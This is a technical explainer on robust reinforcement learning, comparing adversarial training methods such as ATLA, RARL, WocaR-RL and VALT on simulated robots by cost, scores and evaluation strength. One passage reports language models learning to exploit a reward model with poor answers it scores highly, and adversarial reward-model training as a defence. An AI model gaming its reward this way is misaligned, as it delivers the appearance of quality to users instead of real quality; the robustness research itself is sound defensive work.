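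The weight $\kappa$ must be chosen carefully. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) raised it step by step on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. At $\kappa=1$, the policy's return without disturbance was 1,436, compared with 3,705 at the setting they used elsewhere. None of the values they tried made the policy as robust as one trained with the method they proposed instead.

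### ATLA: an adversary that learns to falsify observations

They wanted another method because a smooth network can still represent a bad policy. They built a small grid with a target and several traps, and gave the agent an exact table of values instead of a neural network, so smoothing the network was not an option. The adversary could report a neighbouring square instead of the true one. Under this attack, the policy that was optimal without an adversary repeatedly ran into a trap. A policy with a little memory, a controller with eight internal states, cancelled almost all of the adversary's effect.

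ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries) therefore trains the policy against an adversary network. For a fixed policy, the adversary faces an ordinary decision process: it sees the true state, its action is the error it adds to the observation, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can train it, without access to the policy's weights. Zhang and colleagues used PPO for both players:

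1. Hold the adversary fixed, run the policy on falsified observations, and collect a batch.
2. Update the policy on that batch.
3. Hold the policy fixed, run both again, and collect a second batch with the true states, the errors and the reversed rewards.
4. Update the adversary on the second batch and return to step 1.

In step 2 the policy and its value estimate have to learn from the falsified observations, because learning from the true states gave worse results. A falsified observation can't be detected on its own but may be detectable from a sequence, so the experimenters also trained policies with an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries information forward from earlier steps. They backpropagated through up to 100 steps.

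The learned adversary is a stronger attack than the earlier ones. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, ordinary PPO earned a return of 5,687 undisturbed and 268 under the strongest earlier attack. Under the learned adversary it earned −872, because the robot walked the wrong way. The adversary was less successful when used alone for training. Each cell in the table below gives the undisturbed return, then the lowest return under six types of attack.

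| Task | PPO | SA-PPO | ATLA | ATLA with memory and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 / 636 | 3,705 / 1,076 | 2,559 / 976 | 3,291 / 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 / 1,086 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 3,842 / 3,239 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 / −660 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 6,157 / 4,806 |
| Ant | 5,687 / −872 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

In the paper's reported scores, SA-PPO did better under attack than ATLA without memory on all four tasks, although the text claims that ATLA beats it on Hopper and Walker2d. The most robust policies came from combining the learned adversary with an LSTM and a penalty like SA-PPO's, with a two-step inner loop. This procedure requires the adversary's environment steps, the inner loop and a slower network. PPO trained with an LSTM but no adversary scored −513 on Ant and −886 on HalfCheetah under attack, so memory alone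 was not enough.

### RARL: an adversary that pushes

In robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), the adversary applies physical forces to the robot and doesn't alter its sensor readings. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) reasoned in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* that many simulator errors act like extra forces. High friction, for example, resembles a force at the foot against the direction of motion. Training against such forces means an engineer doesn't have to list every parameter that might be wrong. Their adversary pushes Hopper's foot, both feet of Walker2d, or the torso and both feet of HalfCheetah, and it earns whatever reward the robot loses. It observes the same state as the robot at every step, so it can learn to push when the robot is least stable.

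Training alternates in longer phases than ATLA's usual single batches:

1. Hold the adversary fixed. Collect episodes in which both players act, keep the robot's part of the record, and update the robot's policy. Do this $N_\mu$ times.
2. Hold the robot's policy fixed. Collect new episodes, keep the adversary's part, and update the adversary. Do this $N_\nu$ times.
3. Return to step 1.

The base learner was TRPO, a predecessor of PPO that limits how far each update can move the policy. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random starting weights. On HalfCheetah, Swimmer, Hopper and Walker2d, RARL's average return was higher than TRPO's even when the test included no disturbance. Both methods ran for 500 iterations, but each RARL iteration includes at least two rounds of data collection, so RARL used at least twice as much simulator data if all rounds were the same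 size.

The engineer sets the adversary's strength by limiting the force it can apply. If the limit is zero, RARL is the same as ordinary training. Very large forces make learning unstable, according to Pinto and colleagues, and the robot learns nothing if the adversary can always topple it.

### Adding up the bill

A simple account shows how these procedures compare. Take the time of an ordinary training run as 1. Collecting data takes a share $f$ of it, and updating the networks takes the remaining $1-f$. Suppose an inner loop adds $K$ gradient steps to every update, and each step costs a fraction $k$ of an ordinary update. The loop then adds $(1-f)kK$, and training time rises by the factor

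$$1+(1-f)\,kK$$

With $f=0.5$, $k=0.3$ and $K=10$, the factor is 2.5.

The value 0.3 for $k$ is a reasonable guess. An ordinary update runs the policy and value networks forwards, then computes gradients for each network's layers and weights. That is three operations per network, or six in total, each needing roughly the same compute. An inner step needs only the policy's output and the gradient with respect to the policy's input, so it uses two of the six operations, or about a third of the compute. The estimate ignores fixed overheads, which matter for small networks on fast processors.

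A learned adversary adds a different cost. If it collects $a$ times as many environment steps as the policy and updates a network of similar size, it adds about $a$ to the factor, whatever the value of $f$. With $a=1$, the cost doubles:

| Share of time spent on data collection | Ten-step inner loop | Learned adversary, $a=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1.3 | 2.0 |

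An inner loop and a learned adversary add the same amount of training time when data collection takes two thirds of the time. With a slow simulator or a real robot, an inner loop adds little time and a learned adversary adds a lot. With a simulator that runs thousands of robots in parallel on a graphics processor, the inner loop can add more time than the learned adversary.

Robust training often needs more rounds to converge as well, because the task is harder. If the policy needs $c$ times as many environment steps, the factor for one run becomes

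$$c\,\big(1+a+(1-f)\,kK\big)$$

It is 5 for $c=2.5$ and $a=1$ without an inner loop. A two-step inner loop, with $f$ and $k$ as before, raises it to 5.75.

Tuning multiplies the number of training runs. Even if the engineer knows the disturbance limit $\epsilon$ that the policy will face in use, a different limit may work better in training. Nie and colleagues, who disturb the policy's actions, tested at a limit of 0.2 and got the best results from training limits between 0.20 and 0.25, depending on the attack. Suppose an engineer tries four limits and three schedules for the adversary, with one run for each combination, and then trains the best combination five times to check that the result is repeatable. This takes 17 runs, compared with five for a project with known PPO settings.

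Published results depend heavily on settings. For HalfCheetah with SA-PPO's penalty, the 2021 paper reports scores of 3,632 undisturbed and 3,028 under attack, while Li and colleagues later measured 4,780 and 1,443 at the same error limit. The two groups used different attacks but the same undisturbed test, so they must have trained quite different policies under the same name.

Evaluation can take more compute than training. Each learned attack requires its own training run, and one attack may not expose a weakness that another does. For each combination of method and task, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 policies, attacked all of them, and reported the one with median robustness. They tested each policy against hundreds of separate adversaries. Their main comparison covers seven methods on four tasks, which makes 588 policies if they trained 21 for every combination. A project that needs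 only one good policy can train fewer, but testing only against the adversary used in training gives no estimate of the worst case.

### Why alternating training can go round in circles

Alternating training can also fail to produce a useful policy, even if both players learn correctly. For example, let $x$ be how far a robot leans to the left and $y$ the strength of a wind from the left, with negative values for the right. Leaning into the wind helps, so let the return be $xy$. The robust choice is to stand upright, at $x=0$, where no wind can lower the return.

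The robot first adjusts its lean while the wind stays fixed, and then the adversary adjusts the wind while the lean stays fixed. Gradient steps change the two numbers as follows, where $a$ and $b$ (unrelated to the $a$ above) are the learning rate times the number of steps in each player's phase:

$$x_{\text{new}}=x+a\,y,\qquad y_{\text{new}}=y-b\,x_{\text{new}}$$

If $a=b=1$ and the robot starts with a lean of 1 and no wind, the pair $(x,y)$ after successive rounds is $(1,-1)$, $(0,-1)$, $(-1,0)$, $(-1,1)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, which is where it began. The robot leans left, then right, then left, and passes through the upright position without staying there. Smaller values of $a$ and $b$ slow the cycle but don't end it. If $ab$ exceeds 4, the swings grow. With $a=b=3$, the lean goes from 1 to −8 to 55 in successive rounds. Long phases, in which each player adapts thoroughly to an opponent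 that is about to change, therefore make the problem worse.

In a real simulator, limits on force and torque keep the values from growing without limit, but the policy may still alternate between two behaviours, unlearning each in turn. The saved policy then depends on when training stopped. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) describes a related weakness of ATLA, in which the policy may adapt to the type of attacker used in training.

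Not every task behaves like the example. If leaning also uses energy, small steps spiral inwards and training settles. Pinto and colleagues even found that returns on tasks such as Hopper varied less between RARL runs than between TRPO runs. But Nie and colleagues got poor results when they retrained the two action-robust methods of Tessler and colleagues, which also use a learned adversary. Without disturbances, the better of the two scored 705 on Ant, against 5,548 for ordinary TD3, and 1,461 on HalfCheetah, against 9,745. Scores this low mean that the run was wasted, but the cause could be cycling, an adversary that was too strong or settings that didn't suit the task. Nie and colleagues were also testing these methods as competitors to their own.

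The usual remedies slow or weaken the adversary, but they add settings that must be chosen. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library of robust algorithms with a common test suite, lists its settings for each task. For RARL with TRPO on Hopper, the policy and the adversary take equal turns from the start. On a car-racing task, the adversary waits for 300,000 steps, gets one turn for every five of the policy's, and applies no force with probability 0.5. GRAD's collections of old policies and adversaries also guard against forgetting, but this requires training and comparing many networks.

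### Measured costs

The clearest timings come from Nie and colleagues. Their methods, OA-PPO and OA-TD3 (OA stands for "optimal adversary-aware"), train an additional Q-function to estimate the return under the worst action disturbances. They have no adversary network and search for each disturbance with an inner loop of 15 to 20 gradient steps. All runs used an AMD EPYC 7763 processor and an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card. The last column gives the time at which the robust method reached the base learner's nominal return.

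| Method and task | Base learner | Robust method, equal steps | Robust method, equal nominal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| OA-PPO, Walker2d | 1.60 h | 3.05 h | 1.48 h |
| OA-PPO, Ant | 1.75 h | 3.20 h | 2.35 h |
| OA-TD3, Walker2d | 1.87 h | 5.41 h | 2.70 h |
| OA-TD3, Hopper | 2.10 h | 5.48 h | 2.31 h |
| OA-TD3, HalfCheetah | 2.10 h | 5.52 h | 2.35 h |

For the same number of steps, OA-PPO took 1.8 to 1.9 times as long as PPO, and OA-TD3 took 2.6 to 2.9 times as long as TD3. Nie and colleagues attribute most of the extra time to the inner loop, which is hard to run in parallel because each of its steps starts from the previous result. With $f=0.5$, $k=0.3$ and $K=15$, the formula predicts a factor of 3.25. This is far too high for PPO, probably because data collection took more than half of the time.

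The difference between the two methods also fits this explanation. With the paper's settings, PPO makes 320 updates for every 2,048 environment steps, or about one every six steps. TD3 makes an update at every step, so it spends a larger share of its time on updates, which the inner loop slows down. OA-TD3 also searches twice whenever it updates the policy, once for the Q-function and once for the policy.

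Much of the gap in training time closed when the robust runs stopped at the base learner's nominal return. OA-PPO on Walker2d needed 978,000 steps and finished slightly sooner than PPO, while OA-TD3 took 10% to 44% longer than TD3. This comparison favours the robust methods, because the base learner's time covers its whole budget even if its return levelled off long before the end. The robustness scores also come from longer runs. On Walker2d, full-length OA-PPO training raised the return under the strongest attack from 1,319 to 1,936, but a policy from the halfway point may not be equally robust.

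According to Chen and colleagues, ATLA's released configuration runs for 2,441 iterations of 2,048 environment steps, or about five million steps in total. That is 2.5 times as many as PPO and SA-PPO, which get 976 iterations, or about two million steps. Chen and colleagues count the five million as steps of the policy. If the adversary's batches are additional, as the published algorithm suggests, the total is about ten million, or five times PPO's. Some of ATLA's advantage over PPO in the first table could therefore come from longer training. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* identifies adversary training as a possible bottleneck and reports that a version of ATLA with a more efficient adversary learns robust policies faster when the step budget is cut by half or more.

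A much larger example comes from language models. Developers often train these by reinforcement learning against a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to score answers. The language model may then start producing poor answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained an adversary, itself a language model, to write such answers. They added about 1,000 of them to the preference data as examples of bad answers, trained a new reward model from scratch, and repeated the process once.

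Ordinary training took 224 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s with 80 GB of memory: 32 for a reward model with eight billion parameters and 192 for the language model trained against it. Each adversarial round added 192 GPU-hours for the adversary and 32 for a new reward model, so two rounds brought the total to 672. The language model then kept improving for two to three times as many steps before it began to exploit the reward model. Bukharin and colleagues consider the threefold increase in compute justified. Producing the reward model alone, including training the adversaries, took 480 GPU-hours instead of 32, a 15-fold increase.

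The headline ratios, 1.9, 2.9, 2.5 and 3, are similar, but they can't be averaged into a general estimate of the extra computation robustness requires because they measure different things. Two compare hours on a single machine, one compares environment steps, and one compares card-hours for a whole sequence of training stages. Steps don't convert reliably into hours. On Walker2d with Nvidia H100 cards, Chen and colleagues measured 0.80 hours for two million steps of PPO and 1.60 hours for one million steps of SAC. Their PPO time had a standard deviation of 0.29 hours across three runs. Nie and colleagues give only single figures, and their PPO time on the same task, using an older card, was 1.60 hours, twice as long.

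The four ratios exclude tuning, failed runs and evaluation. For a new project, an engineer will learn more from timing a few hundred ordinary updates to find $f$, then switching on the inner loop to find $k$. No formula predicts how many runs will fail, but a short trial with several random seeds can show this.

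## Ways to make robust training cheaper

Most of the extra computation in robust training comes from inner gradient steps or from the environment steps of a learned adversary. Some methods reduce it by computing limits on what a policy could do under any permitted sensor error, instead of searching for the worst one. Others use experience the agent has already collected to estimate how much harm an adversary could do.

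### Bounds instead of attacks

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a range for every value inside a neural network, layer by layer, starting from the range of each input. If a layer computes $z=Wx+b$ and its input ranges have midpoints $c$ and half-widths $r$, then its output ranges have midpoints $Wc+b$ and half-widths $|W|r$, where $|W|$ is the weight matrix with each entry replaced by its absolute value.

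For example, take a policy that reads $x_1=1.0$ and $x_2=0.5$, each with an error of at most 0.1. Its hidden layer has two neurons:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,2x_2-x_1)$$

Before the maximum with zero, the first neuron has midpoint 0.5 and half-width 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so it lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The second has midpoint 0 and half-width 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so it lies between −0.3 and 0.3 before the maximum and between 0 and 0.3 after it.

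Let the Q-value of steering left be $h_1+h_2$ and that of steering right $h_2+0.2$. Without errors these are 0.5 and 0.2, so the agent steers left. IBP gives a range of 0.3 to 1.0 for left and 0.2 to 0.5 for right. Because the ranges overlap, IBP can't prove that the agent will always steer left.

In fact it always will, because the difference between the two Q-values is $h_1-0.2$, which is never below 0.1. IBP fails to show this because it treats the two Q-values as independent, although both contain $h_2$. It also overstates the range of the Q-value for left, because no single input gives both neurons their lowest values or both their highest. The true range is 0.45 to 0.7.

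IBP is imprecise but fast. It needs about two matrix products per layer instead of one and doesn't iterate, whereas a ten-step PGD search has to evaluate and differentiate the network ten times in a row.

RADIAL, a method from 2021, turns these bounds into a training loss. For DQN it penalises overlap between the range of the preferred action $a$ and the ranges of worse actions $y$. Leaving out a safety margin, the penalty is

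$$\sum_{y}\big(Q(s,a)-Q(s,y)\big)\,\max\big(0,\ \overline Q(s,y)-\underline Q(s,a)\big)$$

where $\overline Q$ and $\underline Q$ are the upper and lower bounds. In the example, the gap between the actions is 0.3 and the overlap is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so the penalty is 0.06. The gap serves as a weight, since confusing two actions of nearly equal value does little harm. Here the penalty falls on a policy that was already safe. Loose bounds can therefore make training more cautious than the task requires.

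### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

As the grid with traps showed, a policy can be smooth but still bad. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that can walk home along two routes, one of which passes close to a bomb. A penalty on changed actions gives the agent no reason to choose the route farther from the bomb.

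Their method, WocaR-RL (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning), therefore trains a second Q-function, which estimates the return under the worst possible attack. It rests on a modified Bellman equation:

$$\underline Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\min_{a'\in A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s')}\underline Q(s',a')\Big]$$

Here $A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s')$ is the set of actions an attacker could induce in the next state by falsifying the observation. Liang and colleagues proved that repeating these updates converges to the policy's return under the strongest attack. The updates use transitions the agent has already recorded, so they need neither an attacker nor extra environment steps.

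The method finds the inducible actions from bounds on the network. If there are finitely many actions, an action belongs to the set when its upper bound exceeds the lower bound of every other action. In the steering example, the set contains both left and right. If the next reward is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and the worst-case values are 0.4 for left and 0.1 for right, the training target is 1 + 0.99 × 0.1, or about 1.10. The correct target is about 1.40, because no attacker could make this agent steer right. Loose bounds can therefore make the estimate too low but never too high, as long as the Q-function is exact.

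For continuous actions, the bounds give a range for each motor command. WocaR-RL then takes 50 gradient steps to find the combination of commands with the lowest worst-case value. This is still an inner loop, but it searches over the action, which has fewer dimensions than the observation. Liang and colleagues report that the loop takes up 18% of training time.

However, they describe the bounds inconsistently. The published algorithm computes them with IBP, but according to the notes on the experiments, the policy's bounds were computed with PGD. If a PGD search misses inducible actions, which it can, the estimate may be too high.

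WocaR-RL trains the policy on a mixture of ordinary and worst-case value. It also includes the penalty on changed actions from SA-PPO, but weights it by how much depends on the decision:

$$w(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

In Pong, this weight is high when the ball is close to the agent's paddle and low when the choice of action makes little difference. Adding the weight to plain SA-PPO made it more robust too.

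Liang and colleagues timed five robust methods on Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti graphics cards. PA-ATLA is ATLA with a more efficient adversary. Steps are in millions.

| Method | Hopper, hours | Hopper, steps | Ant, hours | Ant, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 3.0 | 2.0 | 8.9 | 10.0 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 3.2 | 4.0 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| WocaR-PPO | 2.3 | 2.0 | 8.7 | 7.5 |
| PA-ATLA | 5.2 | 5.0 | 12.3 | 10.0 |
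| ATLA | 5.6 | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.0 |

On Hopper, WocaR-PPO took less than half as long as either method with a learned adversary. On Ant, it took about 30% less time than those methods, but only 2% less than SA-PPO. WocaR-PPO and ATLA both took slightly over an hour per million steps, so almost all of the time saved on Hopper came from needing fewer steps.

Some of these figures are doubtful. WocaR-PPO does everything that SA-PPO does and also trains another network, yet it finished the same number of steps sooner on Hopper, probably because the two programs compute the penalty differently. The text of the paper also gives four hours for WocaR-PPO on Ant, less than half the figure in its table. The comparison leaves out ordinary PPO, so it measures the time WocaR-PPO saves relative to other robust methods but not the time that robust training adds.

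The table's step counts for ATLA seem to leave out the steps used to train the adversary. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, put the total at 10 million steps on Hopper and 20 million on Ant, twice the figures in the table.

On Atari games, training for six million frames took 35 hours with SA-DQN (DQN with the penalty on changed actions), 17 with RADIAL and 18 with WocaR-RL. Under the strongest attack, with pixel errors of up to 3/255, WocaR-RL scored highest on all four games tested. On BankHeist it scored 754, compared with 489 for SA-DQN and 508 for RADIAL, which took only one hour less to train.

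### Using the agent's own critic as the adversary

SAC is off-policy, meaning it reuses experience from older versions of the policy. It needs far fewer environment steps than PPO, but it is hard to combine with a learned adversary because the best attack depends on the current policy. The policy changes with every update, so stored experience soon becomes misleading for the adversary.

Nakanishi and colleagues found a way around this with VALT (virtual alternative training). The adversary's gain is the agent's loss, so the agent's Q-function already contains the adversary's values. If the true state is $s$ and the adversary shows $\hat s$, the value to the adversary is

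$$Q_{\mathrm{adv}}(s,\hat s)=-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|\hat s)}\big[Q(s,a)\big]$$

Suppose the Q-function gives 80 for steering left and 30 for steering right. If the policy sees the true state, it steers left with probability 0.9, for an expected value of 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 30 = 75. If it sees a false reading, it steers left with probability 0.4, and the expected value falls to 50. The program can calculate this loss of 25 without running the simulator.

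One update of VALT goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of stored transitions.
2. Update the Q-function. For each next state, the adversary falsifies the observation before the policy picks its action.
3. Update the policy on falsified observations, but judge its actions by their value in the true state.

The adversary has two versions. VALT-EPS mixes random errors with the worst error a two-step PGD search finds, and the share of worst errors rises from 0 to 100% during training. VALT-SOFT trains an adversary network only against the Q-function, without environment steps of its own.

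Both are soft-constrained adversaries, an idea that Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2024), in *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary*, had developed earlier. An ordinary adversary may choose any error within a limit. A soft-constrained one pays a price for departing from a distribution $p$ of errors that the engineer considers likely. With one standard choice of price, the best attack is

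$$\nu(\hat s|s)\propto p(\hat s|s)\,\exp\big(-V(s,\hat s)/\alpha\big)$$

where $V(s,\hat s)$ is the agent's value when it acts on $\hat s$. Take three equally likely readings that lead to values of 100, 98 and 90. With $\alpha=4$, the adversary picks the worst reading 82% of the time. With $\alpha=40$ it does so only 38% of the time, close to pure chance.

The distribution $p$ can be Gaussian noise, which is unbounded and describes the errors of many sensors better than a norm ball does. The 2024 version also avoids gradient steps. It draws several errors from $p$, evaluates them all at once, and chooses among them with these weights. This suits a graphics processor because the evaluations are independent. However, a small sample often misses rare, harmful errors, especially when the observation has many dimensions.

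In their 2025 experiments, Nakanishi and colleagues compared VALT with ordinary SAC and two robust versions of it. Robust-SAC adds the penalty on changed actions. SAC-PPO, which they built for the comparison, trains a SAC agent against an adversary that learns with PPO. Each cell gives the undisturbed return, then the lowest return across all attacks.

| Task | SAC | Robust-SAC | SAC-PPO | VALT-EPS | VALT-SOFT |
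|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 10,985 / −51 | 6,350 / 2,026 | 7,487 / 1,823 | 6,027 / 4,647 | 5,881 / 3,584 |
| Hopper | 3,199 / 2,979 | 3,237 / 2,947 | 3,359 / 3,198 | 3,297 / 3,212 | 3,228 / 2,986 |
| Walker2d | 5,866 / 337 | 5,840 / 5,180 | 3,493 / 1,343 | 5,901 / 3,442 | 5,604 / 4,981 |
| Ant | 6,583 / −1,953 | 6,790 / 68 | 6,351 / −354 | 6,332 / 1,487 | 6,719 / 2,757 |

All of these methods except SAC-PPO used between 0.5 million steps (on Hopper) and 3 million (on Ant). The adversary in SAC-PPO needed a further 5 million steps on three tasks and 10 million on Ant. SAC-PPO therefore used 11 times as many steps as VALT on Hopper.

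VALT had a clear advantage on HalfCheetah and Ant, although both versions lost about 45% of the undisturbed return on HalfCheetah. On Walker2d the simpler Robust-SAC did better, and on Hopper ordinary SAC was already so robust that no defence helped much. PPO with an LSTM and the penalty on changed actions reached a worst score of 3,196 on Ant, better than either version of VALT, but it took 10 million steps instead of 3 million.

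VALT's robustness also depends on whether it is trained with the penalty it might have replaced, and the better choice varies by task. VALT-SOFT scored 74 under the worst attack on Ant without the penalty, while adding the penalty on Walker2d reduced VALT-EPS's score from 3,442 to 323. Nakanishi and colleagues reported the more robust setting for each task, so an engineer with a new task should expect to try both.

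VALT needs fewer environment steps, but not much less gradient computation. With the penalty on, VALT-EPS takes six inner gradient steps per update, two each for the Q-function, the policy and the penalty. Robust-SAC takes five, and they need less computation because they don't run through the Q-function. Nakanishi and colleagues found that also running PGD at every environment step was too slow, so VALT-EPS collects its data under random errors.

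The agent must train against the adversary as well as estimate its effect. In runs on Ant without the penalty, VALT-EPS achieved an undisturbed return of 6,251, which fell to 3 when Nakanishi and colleagues left the adversary out of the policy update. They saw a similar collapse on all four tasks when they combined SAC with WocaR-RL's worst-case Q-function. They attribute this to value estimates that become more and more pessimistic while the policy never learns to cope with the errors behind them. WocaR-RL's savings therefore don't carry over directly to SAC.

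### Distilling a robust copy

Wu and colleagues list distillation as another family of defences. An engineer first trains a policy in the ordinary way, then trains a second network, the student, to reproduce the policy's action probabilities on recorded observations. The second stage needs no rewards and few or no new environment steps.

The engineer can make the student more robust by penalising its Jacobian, the table of derivatives of each output with respect to each input. If the derivatives are small, a small sensor error can't change the output much, at least near the input where the derivatives were computed. Each update requires the gradient of a gradient, which takes a fixed amount of computation and involves no search.

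But a derivative describes the network at only one point. For example, if the output is $20\max(0,\,x-1.03)$ and the reading is $x=1$, the derivative and the penalty are both zero. An error of 0.05 would still take the reading to 1.05 and raise the output by 0.4. A PGD search that started at a random point could find this increase, which the Jacobian penalty at $x=1$ misses. The student also inherits its teacher's plans, so if the teacher walks home past the bomb, the student will too, though its actions will be steadier.

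### Does parallel simulation solve the problem?

A graphics processor can simulate thousands of robots at once, so collecting environment steps takes very little time. The 5 million additional steps for SAC-PPO's adversary would take almost 28 hours on a real robot that makes 50 decisions a second, but 50 seconds in a simulator that produces 100,000 steps a second.

Inner gradient steps don't become cheaper in the same way, because each step of a search still has to wait for the one before. Suppose an ordinary training run spends nine hours on simulation and one hour on updates, and parallel simulation makes the first part 100 times faster. With the cost formula of the previous section and the same assumptions (each inner step costs 0.3 of an update, and a learned adversary doubles both data and updates), the totals are:

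| Training | Slow simulator | Parallel simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.0 h | 1.1 h |
| With bounds that double the cost of each update | 11.0 h | 2.1 h |
| With a learned adversary | 20.0 h | 2.2 h |
| With a ten-step inner loop | 13.0 h | 4.1 h |

Every kind of training runs faster on the parallel simulator than on the slow one. However, training with the inner loop takes 3.75 times as long as ordinary training on the parallel simulator, up from 1.3 times on the slow one. It also takes almost twice as long as training with a learned adversary on the parallel simulator, although it took much less time on the slow one.

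Parallel simulation thus makes ATLA and bounds more attractive relative to VALT, which mainly saves environment steps. VALT is more attractive when the simulator is slow or part of the training happens on a real machine.

### When the test attack is too weak

A defence that takes little compute to train can look strong if it is tested only against a weak attack. On the Atari game RoadRunner, a policy trained with RADIAL scored 38,576 under ten-step PGD with pixel changes of up to 3/255, not far below its score of 44,675 without an attack. It scored only 1,290 under PA-AD, an attack that learns which actions to induce and then computes the pixel changes that induce them.

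More PGD steps would not have revealed the problem, because the robust agents' scores fell no further when Liang and colleagues tried 50. However, MinBest, an attack that takes a single gradient step to make the preferred action less likely, reduced RADIAL's score to 8,476. This was a larger drop than ten PGD steps caused, a sign that the longer search was probably optimising the wrong objective.

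Learned attacks can fail too. Nakanishi and colleagues attacked PPO policies trained with the penalty on changed actions. On Walker2d, the return without an attack was 4,323. The strongest adversary from about seventy PPO training runs lowered it only to 3,967, whereas adversaries trained with SAC lowered it to 281 with only four runs for each type of attack.

Comparisons between defences are also less reliable when the attack uses the policy's own Q-function. On HalfCheetah, this attack left ordinary SAC with a return of 3,424, while a learned adversary reduced it to −51. Against VALT-EPS, the Q-function attack was the most harmful of those tried, leaving a return of 4,647. VALT's Q-function has learned what happens under attack, so it guides the attacker better than ordinary SAC's does. Judged by this attack alone, VALT would seem to offer only a modest improvement over ordinary SAC.

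An engineer can detect a weak test in several ways:

- Raise the error limit far beyond anything realistic. If the return doesn't collapse, the attack is at fault.
- Attack with errors computed against a different policy. If they do more harm than errors computed against the policy itself, its gradients are misleading the attacker.
- Train adversaries with at least two algorithms and report the lowest return, since each attack can only show that the worst case is at least that bad.

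It also helps when other researchers repeat the test. When Nakanishi and colleagues retrained WocaR-PPO, its worst score was lower than the original on three of four tasks, including HalfCheetah (1,566 instead of 4,269) and Ant (−637 instead of 3,164). It was higher on Walker2d (3,791 instead of 2,722). Their version had no LSTM, whereas Liang and colleagues report using one in the original, and the attacks also differed. The published score may therefore depend on the network's memory as much as on the worst-case Q-function.

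The table below lists each method's extra work per update and the hardest test these two groups ran on it.

| Method | Extra gradient work | Extra environment steps | What it protects | Strongest attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust-SAC | 5 inner steps | None | Each single action | Adversaries trained with PPO and SAC |
| RADIAL-PPO | Bounds, no loop | None by design, but twice SA-PPO's total on Hopper | Each single action | Adversaries trained with PPO |
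| WocaR-PPO | Bounds, a 50-step search over actions, and the penalty | None | Long-term return | Adversaries trained with PPO and SAC |
| SAC-PPO | Adversary updates, plus 2 inner steps if the penalty is on | 5 to 10 million | Long-term return | Adversaries trained with PPO and SAC |
| VALT-EPS | 4 inner steps, plus 2 if the penalty is on | None | Long-term return | Adversaries trained with PPO and SAC |
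| VALT-SOFT | About one adversary update, plus 2 inner steps if the penalty is on | None | Long-term return | Adversaries trained with PPO and SAC |

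## Testing whether robustness carries over

Most of the scores so far come from tests that repeat the training disturbance. For example, a policy trained against sensor errors of 0.05 is tested against sensor errors of 0.05. This shows whether the training worked, but not how the policy will cope with a worn motor, a heavier load or a sensor error of 0.1. An engineer has to test for carry-over separately, and a policy can pass one such test and fail another.

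### Four separate questions

Take a walking robot whose policy trained on a flat floor against an adversary that falsified each sensor reading by up to 0.05. Four questions about it need separate tests:

| Question | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| Does the policy withstand stronger disturbances of the trained kind? | Sensor errors of 0.075, 0.10 and 0.15 |
| Does it withstand a different kind of disturbance? | Noisy or delayed motor commands |
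| Does it withstand a new adversary? | Sensor errors of up to 0.05, chosen by an adversary trained from scratch against the finished policy |
| Does it work in a different environment? | A heavier body, a slippery floor, a slope or another simulator |

Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether robustness carries over to stronger disturbances. They trained PPO on Walker2d with and without random noise of standard deviation 0.2, then tested the resulting policies with noise up to twice as strong. The table gives average returns over 12 training runs, with 20 test episodes each.

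| Noise in the test | Trained with it? | No noise | Noise of 0.2 | Noise of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On observations | No | 3,724 | 2,522 | 938 |
| On observations | Yes | 3,683 | 3,036 | 1,304 |
| On actions | No | 3,679 | 2,096 | 920 |
| On actions | Yes | 3,597 | 3,044 | 1,952 |

Under action noise of 0.4, the policy trained with noise kept 54% of its undisturbed return, while the other policy kept 25%. The benefit was smaller under observation noise, where they kept 35% and 25% respectively.

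Training on Walker2d with random body mass, wind, friction and gravity did not improve the return in new environments that varied in the same ways. At the trained amount of variation, the return was 2,985, against 3,229 for ordinary PPO. Across all five tasks, however, Zhao and colleagues found that this training often helped against noise on observations and actions, which was absent from training. Robustness can therefore carry over to a different kind of disturbance even when there is no clear gain against the intended one.

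### A test procedure

An engineer can answer all four questions with the following steps:

1. Before training, write down the test disturbances and their sizes. Set aside a separate, smaller set for choosing settings and checkpoints, which are saved versions of the policy.
2. Train the base learner without disturbances, the base learner with domain randomisation, and the robust method, each with at least five random seeds.
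3. Pick a checkpoint from every run by the same rule and freeze its weights.
4. Measure the nominal return.
5. Increase the training disturbance in steps, to at least three times the training limit.
6. Apply the other kinds of disturbance one at a time, then in combinations that the machine is likely to meet.
7. Train new adversaries against each frozen policy, using at least two algorithms and several settings, and keep the lowest return.
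8. Run the policies in environments outside the training range.
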